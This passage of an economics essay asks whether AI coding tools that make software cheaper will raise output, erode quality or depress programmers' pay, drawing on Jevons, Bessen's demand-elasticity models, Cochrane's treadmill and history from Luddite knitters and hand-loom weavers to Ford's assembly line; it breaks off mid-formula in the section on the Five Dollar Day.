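# Cheaper Software: Does Faster Production Mean More Output, or Lower Quality and Pay?

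## What can happen when a product becomes cheaper to make

For most of the history of computing, the main cost of software was the time of the people who wrote it. AI tools have cut that time. Coding assistants suggest code as a person writes, while coding agents carry out programming tasks over many steps with little or no supervision. The effects of such savings are an old question in economics, and people debated them for coal, cloth, cars and farm crops long before software. The same gain in speed can have quite different effects in different industries.

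If a team of ten learns to do its work in half the time, it can make twice as much, or make the same amount and spend the spare hours improving it. Everyone can also work half days, or the employer can dismiss five people and keep the other five working full time. If competitors have become just as fast, the price may fall until customers get most of the gain. Productivity, meaning output per hour of work, doubles in most of these cases. But if the team spends the spare hours on improvements, it finishes the same number of units in the same hours, so the gain appears in the productivity figures only if someone measures quality.

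It is therefore useful to track four outcomes separately: how much people produce, how good it is, how fast they have to work, and what happens to jobs and pay. Commentators often treat evidence about one as evidence about another. A sharp rise in the number of code changes does not necessarily mean that users have more working software, and programming jobs can remain plentiful while pay falls or the work gets harder.

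### Jevons on coal and seamstresses

The best-known argument that using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it concerns coal. In *The Coal Question* (1865), a book about how long Britain's cheap fuel would last, the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more economical use of coal in manufacturing would lead the country to burn more of it. Many of his contemporaries expected better engines and furnaces to make the supply last longer, a view Jevons called "wholly a confusion of ideas."

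Jevons begins his explanation, in the chapter "Of the Economy of Fuel", by noting that the coal an industry burns equals the number of works times the average tonnage each one burns. If blast furnaces come to need less coal for a given yield of iron, profits in the trade rise and attract new capital, the price of iron falls, and buyers want more of it. Eventually the increase in the number of furnaces outweighs the smaller consumption of each, and total coal use rises. His longer example is the steam engine. Thomas Savery's early engine wasted so much heat that it never came into general use; it burned no coal, Jevons remarked, "because its rate of consumption was too high." In under a century, later engineers raised the work done by a given quantity of coal at least tenfold, and the cheaper power drained mines and drove machines that earlier engines could not have served at a profit.

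In *The Coal Question*, Jevons reports that Scottish smelters cut the coal they used per ton of iron to less than a third of the old amount, and that their total coal consumption then grew tenfold. Iron output must therefore have risen at least thirtyfold, though not all of that growth came from the saving, since railways and engineering works would have bought more iron in those decades anyway. Jevons also qualified his argument more than his later admirers do. He excluded household fires, because he thought coal that families saved by accepting less comfort would mostly stay in the ground. He also granted that a saving might not raise coal consumption within a single branch of industry, but argued that cheaper output from that branch would then stimulate the others.

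Economists speak of a Jevons effect, or Jevons paradox, when a fall in the cost of using a resource raises demand so much that total use of the resource goes up. Jevons made this argument about coal, and used labour-saving machinery as a familiar case to make it easier to accept. He wrote that new machines throw people out of work "for the moment", but the cheaper products sell so much better that more people end up employed than before. He gave the example of seamstresses, who had often "gained wages before unthought of" thanks to the sewing machine.

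That passage contains a claim about the amount of work and a claim about pay, and the reasoning on coal supports only the first. The Jevons effect occurs if furnace owners buy more coal in total, whatever the price per ton, but a seamstress cares about her pay per hour. Jevons gave no figure or source for seamstresses' wages, and by the 1880s the London clothing trades were notorious for long hours at very low pay.

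Producing more software would also not necessarily make programmers better off. Newport, a computer scientist who writes about work and technology, describes how people now use the paradox to counter fears of mass layoffs. They argue that if one programmer can do the work of five, software becomes cheap enough that many more people and organisations will pay for their own. Demand would have to grow fivefold just to keep the same programmers employed for the same hours. Newport hopes for that outcome, but he warns that when email and chat made messages nearly free to send, the number of messages soared. The average office worker is now interrupted about every two minutes, which has made the working day worse.

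### When more sales mean more jobs, and when they mean more pay

Whether demand grows enough to preserve jobs depends on its price elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1 percent. Demand is "elastic" when that figure is above 1. The economist James Bessen works this out in a few lines of algebra in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019).

Let A stand for productivity, in units per hour. If labour is the only cost and competition keeps the price down to that cost, then

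price = wage / A.

A worker on $40 an hour who makes two units an hour produces them at $20 each; at four units an hour they cost $10. Now let buyers respond with a constant elasticity e, so that the quantity they buy is proportional to the price raised to the power −e. At a fixed wage the price moves as 1/A, which means that

output grows as A^e.

Each hour of work yields A units, so the hours needed are output divided by A, and

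labour needed grows as A^(e−1).

In the exponent e − 1, the e reflects the extra sales and the −1 reflects the fewer hours each unit takes. At a fixed wage, labour therefore grows only if e is greater than 1. In this model, all customer spending goes to labour, so the number of jobs rises exactly when customers spend more in total on the product, not whenever they buy more units.

The table applies the formulas to a doubling of productivity. Its last column uses the rule for pay derived below instead of assuming a fixed wage.

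| Price elasticity of demand | Output, wage fixed | Labour needed, wage fixed | Wage, if it can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ×1.41 | ×0.71 | ×0.79 |
| 1 | ×2 | ×1 | ×1 |
| 2 | ×4 | ×2 | ×1.26 |

Output rises in every row, including the one where almost three in ten jobs disappear, so a chart of rising production is not evidence that employment rose or fell.

Elasticity is also likely to change as the price falls, a point Bessen adds to Jevons. Buyers have different uses for a product and value them differently. Suppose 100 people would each buy one unit, the first if it cost less than $1, the second if it cost less than $2, and so on up to $100, and suppose labour costs $10 an hour. At eight hours a unit, the price is $80, 20 people buy, and the trade employs 160 hours of work. If the hours per unit halve, the price is $40, 60 people buy, and the trade needs 240 hours. If they halve again,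 the price is $20, 80 people buy, and the work is back to 160 hours. A third halving brings in only ten more buyers and leaves 90 hours. The same improvement in technique created jobs at first and destroyed them later, because by then most people who wanted the product had it. Bessen proves that many common distributions of buyers' valuations have such a turning point, and in *Automation and Jobs* (2019) found the pattern in two centuries of American figures for textiles, steel and cars.

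Optimists and pessimists about programming jobs disagree largely about where software is on that curve. Optimists point to programs that a dentist's practice or a small charity never commissioned because they cost too much. Pessimists can answer that people have a limited number of hours to use software, however cheap it gets. Both points are reasonable, but neither is an estimate of e.

The formula also fits software imperfectly because a copy of a finished program costs almost nothing to make. The price of a product with a million users therefore depends very little on the hours spent writing it. The formula fits custom work better, because the client pays for one program and the labour in it. For mass-market products, the relevant unit is a new program or feature, and companies respond to lower costs partly by making more of these. A monopolist may keep its price the same and take the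 saving as profit, in which case customers have no reason to buy more and the lower cost does not create jobs through higher sales.

Pay needs one more ingredient, the elasticity of labour supply, n, which is the percentage by which the hours that people offer rise when the wage rises by 1 percent. Employers want hours in proportion to A^(e−1) × wage^(−e), since a higher wage raises the price and puts buyers off. Workers offer hours in proportion to wage^n. Setting the two equal gives wage^(e+n) = A^(e−1), so

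the wage moves as A^((e−1)/(e+n)).

With n = 1, doubling productivity raises the hourly wage by 26 percent when e is 2 and lowers it by 21 percent when e is 0.5. Workers whose wage falls can buy the product they make more cheaply, but most people spend only a small part of their money on it.

A tool that makes work faster often makes it easier too, so people who could not do it before can enter the trade. Suppose the tool doubles the number of hours workers offer at any given wage. With e = 2, the newcomers bring the wage back to where it began, and total hours of work double. With e = 0.5, the wage falls by half and total employment stays the same. So a trade can have a hiring boom with no increase in pay, and someone who entered it ten years earlier with a scarce skill may notice only the added competition. This calculation assumes that newcomers are as good as veterans. If newcomers can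 write code with the tool but cannot tell whether it is right, veterans who can tell may become more valuable, and the average wage will not show the widening pay gap between the two groups.

### The treadmill

The formulas compare one equilibrium with another and leave out how people get from the old price to the new one. Jevons had noticed part of that process when he wrote that Britain could not keep an advantage through inventions "as open to our commercial competitors as to ourselves". The American agricultural economist Willard Cochrane built a theory of farm incomes on the same observation in his 1958 book *Farm Prices: Myth and Reality*, and called the result a treadmill.

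*The agricultural treadmill* (Hansen, 2019) describes what happens when farmers find a cheaper way to produce. The first few to adopt the new method profit more because their costs fall while they still sell at the old price. As others copy them, total production grows and the price falls until the early adopters lose their advantage. Farmers who have not adopted the method get the lower price without the lower costs. The cycle repeats with the next method. Cochrane called the first adopter "Mr. Early Bird". *An Essay on Farm Income* (Levins, 2001), written with Cochrane's help, emphasizes the average farmer, who ends up buying the new technology just to maintain his income.

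The same logic applies to anyone who sells what they make. For example, a freelancer might build 10 simple websites a week at $200 each and earn $2,000. A new tool doubles her output, and she earns $4,000. Once every rival has the tool, the price falls to $100, and her 20 websites bring in $2,000 again. A competitor who still makes 10 a week, just as carefully as before, now earns $1,000, so he is under pressure to speed up even if nobody orders him to.

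The example also shows why workers rarely take a productivity gain as free time. In the early weeks, the freelancer could have made her usual 10 websites by Wednesday noon and taken the rest of the week off on full income. After the price falls, she earns half as much for the same half-week. Unless the whole trade limits its output, she can work shorter hours at her old income only while she is ahead of her competitors.

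Those numbers assume that customers buy exactly twice as many websites at half the price, an elasticity of 1. Cochrane considered a harsher case. Reviewing his book in *Book Reviews*, Cavin (1958) summarised the crucial condition, which is that demand for farm products is extremely inelastic, so extra output brings a drastic fall in prices and income. If the elasticity for websites were 0.5 and every seller stayed and doubled production, the price would have to drop to $50 before buyers took them all. Each seller would work as hard as before, make twice as many websites and earn $1,000. With an elasticity of 2, the same output would sell at about $141 per website and each seller would earn roughly $2,800, until that income drew in newcomers and the price fell towards $100. The treadmill operates in every case, but how much it hurts sellers depends on demand and on how easily they can leave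 the trade.

Hansen notes that farmers leave farming slowly because much of their equipment is worth little in other industries. A programmer's ten years of knowledge about one kind of system is a similar asset.

Employees feel this pressure through their employer. The firm collects the $4,000 in the weeks before the price falls, but afterward it needs 20 units from each person to cover the same salary. Demanding more output per hour without a matching rise in pay is called a speed-up, and it can happen even if no manager is especially greedy.

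Cochrane first thought consumers were the winners, because food became cheaper. He later concluded that where governments propped up farm prices, farmers would lose the gain by bidding up the price of land. Levins concludes more broadly that the money goes to whoever has bargaining power, and he identified these as landlords, food processors and the companies that sell the technology. In his example, a landlord and a farmer share $100 from an acre, and farmers outbid one another for the lease until the landlord gets $80. App store owners and sellers of coding tools are in a similar position in software, as long as they face little competition.

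Ole Horn Rasmussen, a researcher at Aalborg University in Denmark, remarked that nobody had tested the treadmill theory empirically, although Cochrane thought in 1996 that much of the evidence since 1958 had supported it. Hansen shows that American wheat yields rose over the long run while real wheat prices fell, but concedes that many other forces affect food prices. He also reports other economists' objections that biofuel and livestock keep adding to the demand for crops, and that farm incomes have lagged behind other incomes even when demand outran supply. Levins thinks the treadmill is a problem only while farmers decide individually, and that deciding together about a technology before anyone adopts it could change who gains. Such joint decisions are difficult for thousands of farmers and even harder for programmers on several continents.

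### Why checking comes under pressure

So far we have assumed that the tool does not change the quality of each unit. That assumption is doubtful for software, because much of the work is finding out whether the product is right.

A change to a program passes through several steps before it reaches users. A programmer writes the code and saves it as a commit, which is a recorded change. The programmer then submits one or more commits as a pull request for others to check and accept. During code review, a colleague reads the proposed change, asks questions and may send it back, usually while automatic tests run. Once the reviewer accepts it, the change joins the product, and the team later publishes a release, a version that users can install or open. Researchers can count the output of each step, but the counts don't necessarily move together, since a tool can double the number of commits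 without changing the number of releases.

Suppose a software change takes 8 hours to make and 2 hours to check. A tool cuts the making to 1 hour and leaves the checking at 2. Making is now eight times as fast, but the whole job has gone from 10 hours to 3, so it is only about 3.3 times as fast. Pass-through is how much of a gain at one step shows up in the finished product, and here the time spent checking limits it.

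The incentive to skip the slow step, checking, has changed even more. Before the tool, a team that skipped the check saved 2 hours in 10, or 20 percent of the cost. With the tool, it saves 2 hours in 3, or 67 percent. In a market like the one for websites, a seller who skipped the check could once undercut careful rivals by a fifth, and can now charge a third of their price. Buyers who cannot see the difference until something breaks will find that hard to resist, and careful sellers have to explain a bill three times as large.

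When programmers write code faster, a firm can end up with a queue of changes waiting for review. Before the tool, a programmer who only writes code produces 5 changes in a 40-hour week, and colleagues need 10 hours to check them. With the tool, the same programmer produces 40 changes, which take 80 hours to check, or the full working week of two colleagues. The firm can hire reviewers, let the queue grow, ask people to review faster, or approve changes without proper checks. Only the last two avoid both extra payroll and delay in the short term.

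The pressure to skip the check does not make skipping it sensible. The check still takes 2 hours, and a serious fault in a payment system does as much damage whether a person took a day or a minute to write it. A firm that bears the cost of its own failures has as much reason to check each change as before. It may even be able to check more. With making down to 1 hour, the team could double the checking to 4 hours and still finish each change in half the original time. The tool may also help with the checking, by writing tests or finding faults, which would shrink the queue. Cheaper production can pay for better software if customers notice quality, or if the maker has to pay when the software fails. Where neither holds, a careful firm has higher costs than rivals that skip the checks.

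How workers are paid can also affect the balance between output and quality. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why so many jobs carry a fixed wage even when the employer could measure output and pay for it. They reasoned that most jobs have several parts that compete for a worker's attention. A piece rate, which is pay per unit made, rewards only the part that the employer can count. If quality is hard to measure, the worker produces more units of lower quality. If the employer guarantees quality by inspection, the worker may neglect something else, such as the care of shared machinery. Their leading example was the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would crowd out curiosity and creative thinking. In the model, the harder it is to measure one part of a job, the weaker the incentive should be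 on every other part that takes time from it, and the best contract can be a flat wage with no bonus. Experiments on piece rates have since tested the prediction.

Programming matches the description closely. Commits, pull requests and lines of code are easy to count, but it is much harder to measure whether a colleague will understand the code next year or whether it has a security flaw. The whole team also has to maintain the shared code, as it would a shared machine. Few programmers are paid a piece rate, but a manager who ranks salaried staff by pull requests when deciding on promotions creates something close to one.

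Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest a way around this problem: give the countable tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, with weak ones. A software firm could reward some people for the volume they write and pay others a plain salary to review it. If writing takes 8 hours and checking takes 2, four-fifths of the work is countable, but if writing falls to 1 hour and checking still takes 2, only a third is.

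## Cloth and clothing, 1811 to 1900

Nineteenth-century knitters, weavers and seamstresses mostly worked for piece rates, so they faced a conflict between quantity and quality every day. Historians can also follow output and employment in cloth over a longer period than in almost any other product.

### The framework knitters

In March 1811 knitters in and around Nottingham began to break knitting frames, the hand-worked machines on which they made stockings for a living. The frame had been invented more than two hundred years earlier. Knitters usually worked at home, on a frame rented from a hosier, the merchant who supplied the yarn and sold the stockings. They were angry about a new method, in which a knitter made a broad sheet of fabric on a wide frame and someone then cut several stockings from it and seamed them together. These "cut-ups" took less work than stockings shaped on the frame,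 but they could come apart at the seams.

Marxists Internet Archive's *A Luddite Manifesto in Nottinghamshire, 1812* reprints the declaration the knitters issued on 1 January 1812 in the name of Ned Lud, an invented leader. They promised to break all frames that made certain "spurious articles" and all frames whose owners paid less than the agreed prices, some of which had been set as recently as 1809 and 1810. They also objected to plain silk work that carried no mark of its quality, and to payment in anything but coin.

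Complaining about bad stockings and low rates together made economic sense. A buyer who cannot tell a cut-up from a properly shaped stocking will not pay extra for the shaped one, so a hosier who sells cut-ups pulls down both the price of good work and the piece rate. A mark of quality would have let buyers see the difference.

Local papers published in Russell's *The Luddites* (1906) support the same conclusion. The writer of one threatening letter told three men to stop making "those bad articles" or see their houses burn. The wide frames used for cut-ups were the most hated, and at Kimberley the rioters justified an attack by alleging that the frames' holder taught knitting to people who had served no apprenticeship. So they were also trying to keep newcomers out. When the owners of some frames broken in January 1812 offered a reward, their poster, reproduced in The National Archives'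 *Why did the Luddites protest?*, stated that the frames had worked "at the FULL PRICE". Russell quotes a figure of 624 frames broken by the end of February 1812, while The Victorian Web puts it at about a thousand.

The knitters had an interest in calling their rivals' goods shoddy, but others called them shoddy too. In February 1812 the poet Lord Byron spoke in the House of Lords against a bill to punish frame-breaking with death. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he said that one man on a new frame did the work of many, and that the product was "inferior in quality" and fit only for export. He blamed most of the distress on the long war with France, which had closed foreign markets. The Earl of Lauderdale answered that better machinery very soon created "a greater demand for labour" in the trades that adopted it, an argument Jevons would make half a century later.

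The knitters' committee also lobbied for more than five months for a bill against fraud in the trade. Luddite Bicentenary's *The Framework-knitters Bill is rejected by the House of Lords* (2012) records that the peers rejected it in one afternoon, after Lauderdale attacked it for interfering in bargains between masters and workmen.

Lauderdale was right about volume. Knitting Together's *The 1844 Royal Commission* gives 29,595 stocking frames in use in 1812 and 48,482 in 1844, a rise of almost two-thirds. Knitters of basic stockings earned around 7 shillings a week, while those who moved into newer lines could earn 11. The newer lines included the cut-ups that the Luddites hated, which ended up paying better than the stockings they defended. Neither wage was enough for much comfort. A factory commissioner in 1833 found knitters sitting back to back with barely room to move, and thought most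 of those over twenty looked "sickly and emaciated". He did not measure hours or speed, so how the pace of work changed is mostly guesswork.

### The hand-loom weavers

Cotton weavers in Britain started from a much stronger position, because mechanised spinning had made them scarce. In the 1780s new spinning mills produced large amounts of cheap yarn, and more weavers were needed to turn it into cloth. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates that the number of hand-loom weavers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. In 1770 a weaver earned about 70 percent of a building labourer's wage. Between 1793 and 1817, before the power loom spread, weavers earned on average 93 percent more than that ratio would have given them, or about a third more than the labourer.

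| Year | Share of cloth woven by power | Power looms (thousands) | Hand-loom weavers (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1812 | 1% | 2.4 | 208 |
| 1820 | 10% | 14 | 240 |
| 1832 | 55% | 100 | 227 |
| 1845 | 95% | 225 | 60 |
| 1860 | 100% | 400 | 10 |

Hand weavers' pay fell well before their numbers did. Their earnings collapsed in the 1820s, but in 1832 the trade still had nearly as many people as at its peak. Anyone who looked only at the number of jobs would have seen little wrong. By the middle of the century, a building labourer earned three to four times as much as a hand weaver. In *The Influence of Machinery Upon Employment* (1893), the English economist Hobson thought that weavers had clung to irregular, badly paid work because they could not adapt. Cochrane's farmers similarly stayed on the land.

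The power loom ruined hand weavers even though it was slower than they were at first. A good hand weaver averaged 65 picks (passes of the shuttle across the cloth) a minute. The first commercially successful power loom, which William Horrocks patented in 1802, averaged 35. But mills could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day, and they hired women, who were paid less than hand weavers. A separate machine that stiffened the yarn before weaving also let one weaver and an assistant look after two looms.

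Allen argues that weavers' high pay made this slow power loom worth building. At the cloth prices of the boom years, a power loom had to run at about 33 picks a minute to cover its costs. If weavers had still earned 70 percent of a labourer's wage, cloth would have been cheaper and the loom would have needed about 70 picks a minute, a speed inventors reached only around 1820. These figures come from a model of a mill's costs, but evidence from Ulster gives the argument some support. Irish manufacturers could have woven linen on slightly modified cotton looms in the 1840s, but they kept weaving by hand because labour was cheap. They switched in the 1850s, after the Famine had reduced the workforce and wages had risen.

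British weavers used more than four times as much cotton yarn in 1845 as in 1820, according to an estimate based on the shares in the table and Allen's assumption that a hand weaver used about 300 pounds a year. Nothing in his account suggests that quality suffered. He follows the price of one standard cloth with a fixed number of threads to the inch, so thinner fabric cannot explain why it got cheaper. As power looms improved, their use also spread from coarse calico to better grades. In Allen's reconstruction, a hand weaver worked 47.5 hours a week and took Sunday and Monday off, whereas in the mills the owner set both the speed of work and the length of the day. The move to mills also shifted the work from men to women, who earned about 11 shillings a week there in 1818.

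### The weavers of New England

Bessen (2008) estimates in *More Machines or Better Machines?* that an American weaver in 1902 produced over 25 times as many yards an hour as a weaver of comparable cloth a century earlier. Better machines raised output per loom almost fourfold. The number of looms each weaver tended rose sevenfold, and Bessen finds that inventions explain only part of that increase. Over the same century, Americans' consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. If American mills supplied all of it, weaving needed about four times as many hours of work in 1900 as in 1800.

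He studied one weaving room with 144 looms at the Lawrence Company in Lowell, Massachusetts, using payroll records from 1833 to 1855. During a business slump in early 1842, the Lowell mills began experimenting with more looms per weaver, and from June the Lawrence Company gave each weaver three instead of two. The weavers could not keep up, so the mills slowed the looms by about 15 percent. The looms took roughly a year and a half to return to their old speed. Meanwhile, the company cut the piece rate in August 1842 and again in January 1843, leaving it 28 percent below its original level.

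The effect on earnings depends on when they are measured. If a weaver made 100 cents a day on two looms, she made about 127 on three slower looms at the old rate. After the second cut, she made about 92 for the same work. Once the looms were back at full speed, she made about 108 and wove 50 percent more cloth than she had on two looms. Demanding that much more output for 8 percent more pay is a speed-up, whether the weaver managed it through skill or effort.

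Whether skill or harder work explains the change is still in dispute. *Political Economy*, an online account of the Lowell mills, describes it as pushing people to work harder: owners cut the piece rate, and workers kept their earnings level only by tending more machines at faster speeds. Bessen thinks skill explains most of it. If the weavers had been trying harder for the money, he argues, output should have peaked in June and July of 1842, when the piece rate was highest. Instead it rose in early 1844, once they had learned to spot a problem on one loom while dealing with another. He also considers whether they had deliberately held back at first, but finds that output did not dip after either pay cut, when a protest would have made the most sense.

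Bessen's argument also explains the timing. The mill lost about 2,800 yards of cloth while teaching a beginner to run two looms, and about 10,500 while teaching her to run three. By 1842 cloth had become cheap relative to wages, so the lost yards mattered less, and weavers were staying long enough to make the training worthwhile. In his model the best number of looms per weaver rises with the wage and with the time she stays, and falls as the price of cloth rises. *Technology and Learning by Factory Workers* (Bessen 2003) found that the mills had until then relied on farm girls who stayed only a while, most of whom could read. Afterwards they increasingly hired local residents, including illiterate and Irish women, who learned more slowly but stayed longer.

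Weavers could be skilled and still have a harder day. In Bessen's model of the loom, each added machine leaves the weaver with less idle time. *The Draper Loom in New England Textiles, 1894–1914* gives six plain looms as the most common estimate per weaver, from the census of 1880, and each loom needed attention at least once every eight minutes. On average, a weaver with two looms therefore had to attend to one at least every four minutes, and a weaver with six at least every 80 seconds. Sarah Bagley, a Lowell weaver on piecework, told state legislators that her health had begun to fail after three years in the mills and that she had been away a third of the previous year (Teaching American History, *Massachusetts Lawmakers Investigate Working Conditions in Lowell*). Her testimony is consistent with the loom figures, but one witness cannot establish how the work affected thousands of women.

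Quality held up partly because machines took over some of the checking. Early power looms had a device that stopped them if the shuttle was out of place, which prevented accidents that could snap hundreds of threads. Another device, common from the 1870s, stopped the loom when the crosswise thread broke or ran out. Bessen compares only plain, coarse cloth of similar thread count, so differences in fabric quality do not distort his productivity figures.

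Weavers' pay rose much more slowly than their output. Between 1835 and 1855, output per weaver-hour rose by about 80 percent and the hourly wage by 9.6 percent, while the wages of unskilled male workers elsewhere in the country rose by about 23 percent. Unskilled American wages multiplied by 2.3 over the whole century. If weavers shared in that rise, most of their gain came outside those two decades, and probably after 1860, so a woman who learned to run a third loom in 1842 may well have left the mill before receiving it.

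### Sewing machines and the seamstress

Jevons was writing only about a decade after sewing machines went on general sale when he claimed that they had brought seamstresses more work and better pay. Hobson's census figures allow a partial check on his claim about jobs. The share of England's workers in the dress trades, a group much wider than machine sewing, was 7.8 percent in 1841 and 10.3 percent in 1851. It then fell at every census, to 8.1 percent in 1881. The population grew by over 40 percent between 1851 and 1881, so the number of people making clothes probably stayed level or rose a little. Because sewing was so much faster, the same number of people must have been making far more clothing. The figures show neither the ruin that hand-loom weavers suffered nor the surge in jobs that Jevons described.

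His claim about pay may have been true for a while. Suppose a woman sews one shirt a day by hand for 12 pence. With a machine she makes five, and at the old rate she earns 60 pence a day. But a sewing machine cost much less than a power loom, fitted into a bedroom and was quick to learn. As others buy machines, the rate might fall to 3 pence a shirt, and she would then earn 15 pence a day.

The middleman took a further share. Under the system that Victorians called "sweating", a merchant gave cut cloth to a subcontractor, who was paid a set price per garment and kept the difference between that price and what he paid his workers. If he keeps a penny on each shirt, the woman earns 10 pence for five shirts, less than she used to get for one, and she may have to pay for the machine out of that. She can earn more only by working longer or by hurrying, which makes the seams worse.

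Hobson noticed that the system lasted partly because employers had little money tied up in equipment. A mill owner with expensive machinery loses money whenever it stands idle, so he wants steady work for his employees. In some of London's sweating trades, such as fur-pulling and artificial flowers, employers owned hardly any equipment and could hire and dismiss workers as the season required. Clothing merchants would have had the same freedom when workers sewed at home on their own machines. Testimony about sweating concentrated on the worst-paid workers, so we cannot work out an average wage from it, and some skilled machinists surely earned more.

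### Why jobs rose and then fell

American makers of broadwoven textiles employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, and primary steel went from over 500,000 to 100,000. Bessen points out that both industries, like carmaking, had earlier added jobs for decades while their productivity rose. In textiles and steel, productivity rose at similar rates when jobs were growing and when they were shrinking, so the speed of improvement cannot explain the difference.

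His explanation starts from the uses that people have for cloth. A first set of clothes is worth a great deal to someone who has none, a second rather less, and curtains less again. Let f(v) be the number of yards that would go to uses worth exactly v a yard, and let F(p) be the share of all those yards worth less than the price p. People buy for every use worth more than the price, so, as a share of the most they could ever want,

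quantity bought = 1 − F(p),

and the price elasticity of demand is

e = p × f(p) / (1 − F(p)).

The top of the fraction measures the uses on the edge of being worthwhile, and the bottom measures those already served. When the price is high, people have bought very little cloth, so a small price cut adds many yards relative to what they had, but once the price is low they have covered almost every use and a further cut adds very little. Bessen gives the example of wardrobes, noting that the average adult owned one set of clothing in the early nineteenth century and that most people had full closets by the middle of the twentieth.

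In the earlier example of 100 buyers with valuations spread evenly up to $100, the formula becomes e = p / (100 − p). The elasticity is 4 at a price of $80, 1 at $50 and 0.25 at $20. As the price falls, jobs grow until it reaches $50 and then shrink. Rising incomes push in the same direction as falling prices, since richer buyers can afford less valuable uses. Bessen proved that such a turning point exists for the normal, lognormal, exponential and uniform distributions. Other distributions may have none. If valuations follow a Pareto distribution, which has a very long tail of high values, elasticity stays the same while the price falls through that tail, and jobs can keep growing throughout.

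Bessen fitted the lognormal version to American consumption per head of each product and got very rough estimates of elasticity near the start and end of each series. The last two columns use the earlier formula to show how a 10 percent gain in productivity would change labour at a fixed wage.

| Industry | Elasticity, early | Elasticity, late | Effect on labour, early | Effect on labour, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
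| Cotton | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) | +11% | −9% |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) | +27% | −8% |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) | +73% | −8% |

He then added population, imports and working hours to predict employment in each industry, and the predictions closely follow its long rise and fall. Employment peaked almost a century later in carmaking than in textiles. The model misses the slump of the 1930s and the wartime boom in vehicle plants, and it overstates jobs in steel after 1982 and in textiles after 1995, when foreign competitors took part of the market.

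Falling prices caused much of the growth in demand. Between 1810 and 2011, American income per head rose thirtyfold, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than eight hundredfold and their inflation-adjusted price fell to about a thousandth. The booms in textiles, steel and cars also each followed an invention: the power loom in 1814, Bessemer's steel process in 1856 and Ford's assembly line in 1913.

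Hobson made the core of this argument in 1893. He wrote that halving the price of one class of goods might triple or quadruple its sales, while the same cut in another might add 20 percent, and that only the first was likely to create work. But he attributed much of England's textile boom to overseas markets opened by cheaper transport, and thought England would have lost textile jobs if it had sold only to itself. An exporting industry can keep growing after demand at home is met, so the British record is a poor guide to any single country's demand. Bessen's model was also fitted after the fact, to three products that almost everyone came to want. Someone studying cotton in 1850 could not have predicted the date of the peak.

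Bessen's model measures yards and hours, so it leaves out much of what workers complained about at the time. It would count a cut-up stocking the same as any other stocking. Bessen notes that better quality can raise demand, but demand in his equations depends only on price and income. Productivity is a single number, A, so the model doesn't distinguish a faster loom from a weaver who has to run one more loom. Nor does it separate line speed from other sources of productivity in the steel and car industries, although line speed became the main grievance in car factories. The wage is set outside the model, which doesn't account for whether a subcontractor keeps part of it.

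Employment totals also don't show whether the same people kept their jobs. Employment in British textiles and dyeing rose from 346,200 in 1851 to 462,400 in 1861, according to figures that Hobson took from the social researcher Charles Booth. That growth makes the industry look healthy, but the mills seldom hired the former hand weavers. Economists called such losses temporary, and Hobson answered that "the life of a workingman is also temporary". By 1881 total employment had fallen to 396,400, while the mills continued to replace men with women.

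## The assembly line and the speed-up, 1913 to the 2010s

Mill owners in Lowell raised output by giving each weaver more looms, and a weaver who fell behind slowed only her own looms. On a moving assembly line, whoever controls the conveyor's speed sets the pace for everyone working along it.

### Ford's moving line

At first, Ford Motor Company assembled each car in one spot, and workmen carried the parts to it. Around April 1913 the company tried a moving line for the flywheel magneto, which supplied the engine's spark. One man had needed about 20 minutes to assemble a magneto. Dividing the job into 29 operations cut the labour to 13 minutes, and raising the line and adjusting its speed cut it to 5. Henry Ford (1922), in *My Life and Work*, wrote that 60 inches a minute was too fast and 18 too slow, so the company settled on 44.

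The chassis came next. Assembling one took 12 hours and 28 minutes of labour when it stood still, and 5 hours and 50 minutes when a windlass dragged it past the workers. By 1914 a waist-high line with smaller tasks had cut this to 1 hour and 33 minutes.

An eightfold gain in one step can make little difference to the price of the whole product. At Ford's old minimum wage of about 26 cents an hour, the 11 hours saved on each chassis were worth less than $3, while a Model T cost $600 in 1913. The company gained more by applying the same methods to engines and other parts, making parts it used to buy, and installing single-purpose machine tools. Much of the growth in output came before the assembly line. Raff and Summers (1986) report in *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?* that output rose from 10,607 cars in 1908 to about 248,000 in 1913, and that the price dropped from $950 to $600 between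 1910 and 1913.

Lower prices brought in more buyers, which made further savings worthwhile. According to *Ford Methods and the Ford Shops* (2021), an article by a curator at The Henry Ford museum, annual output peaked at 1.8 million in 1923 and the price fell as low as $260. Jobs grew too, since carmaking was still on the rising part of the curve that Bessen later fitted to it.

There is less evidence about quality, but an example in *My Life and Work* suggests faster work did not have to be worse. Pistons and their rods had gone to the engine line without inspection, and many came back defective. When a foreman reorganised the job to save time, he also put an inspector at the end of the bench.

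### Why Ford doubled pay

The new jobs were dull. One man put in a bolt, another put on the nut and a third tightened it. An engineering student who worked at Ford for a summer reported that most jobs took five to ten minutes to master. In 1913 about 50,000 people left a workforce that averaged 13,600, most of them without resigning.

In January 1914 the company shortened the working day from nine hours to eight and raised minimum daily pay from about $2.34 to $5. SUNY Press' *The Five Dollar Day* explains that half of the money counted as "profits", which a worker received only if he met the company's standards of efficiency and home life. Inspectors visited workers' homes, and drinking, gambling or untidiness could cost a man his share. The scheme left out women and most men under 22, and from that autumn it made newcomers wait six months to qualify.

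| | 1913 | 1914 | 1915 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average workforce | 13,623 | 12,115 | 18,028 |
| Workers leaving, as a share of the workforce | 370% | 54% | 16% |
| Price of a Model T | $600 | $550 | $490 |
| Company profit (millions) | $27.1 | $31.8 | $40.3 |

Ford could have filled his factory without doubling pay. Men were already queuing for jobs in 1913, and a week after the announcement 12,000 gathered in freezing weather until police turned a fire hose on them. He wasn't looking for more skilled workers either. Raff and Summers use the episode to test efficiency-wage theory, which holds that a firm can increase its profit by paying more than it needs to fill its jobs, if the extra money makes people stay longer or work harder.

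The museum's other account, The Henry Ford's *Ford's Five-Dollar Day*, stresses that training replacements was expensive. Raff and Summers check how much this could matter. Ignoring interest, which is tiny over a single day, a worker costs

wage + q × T

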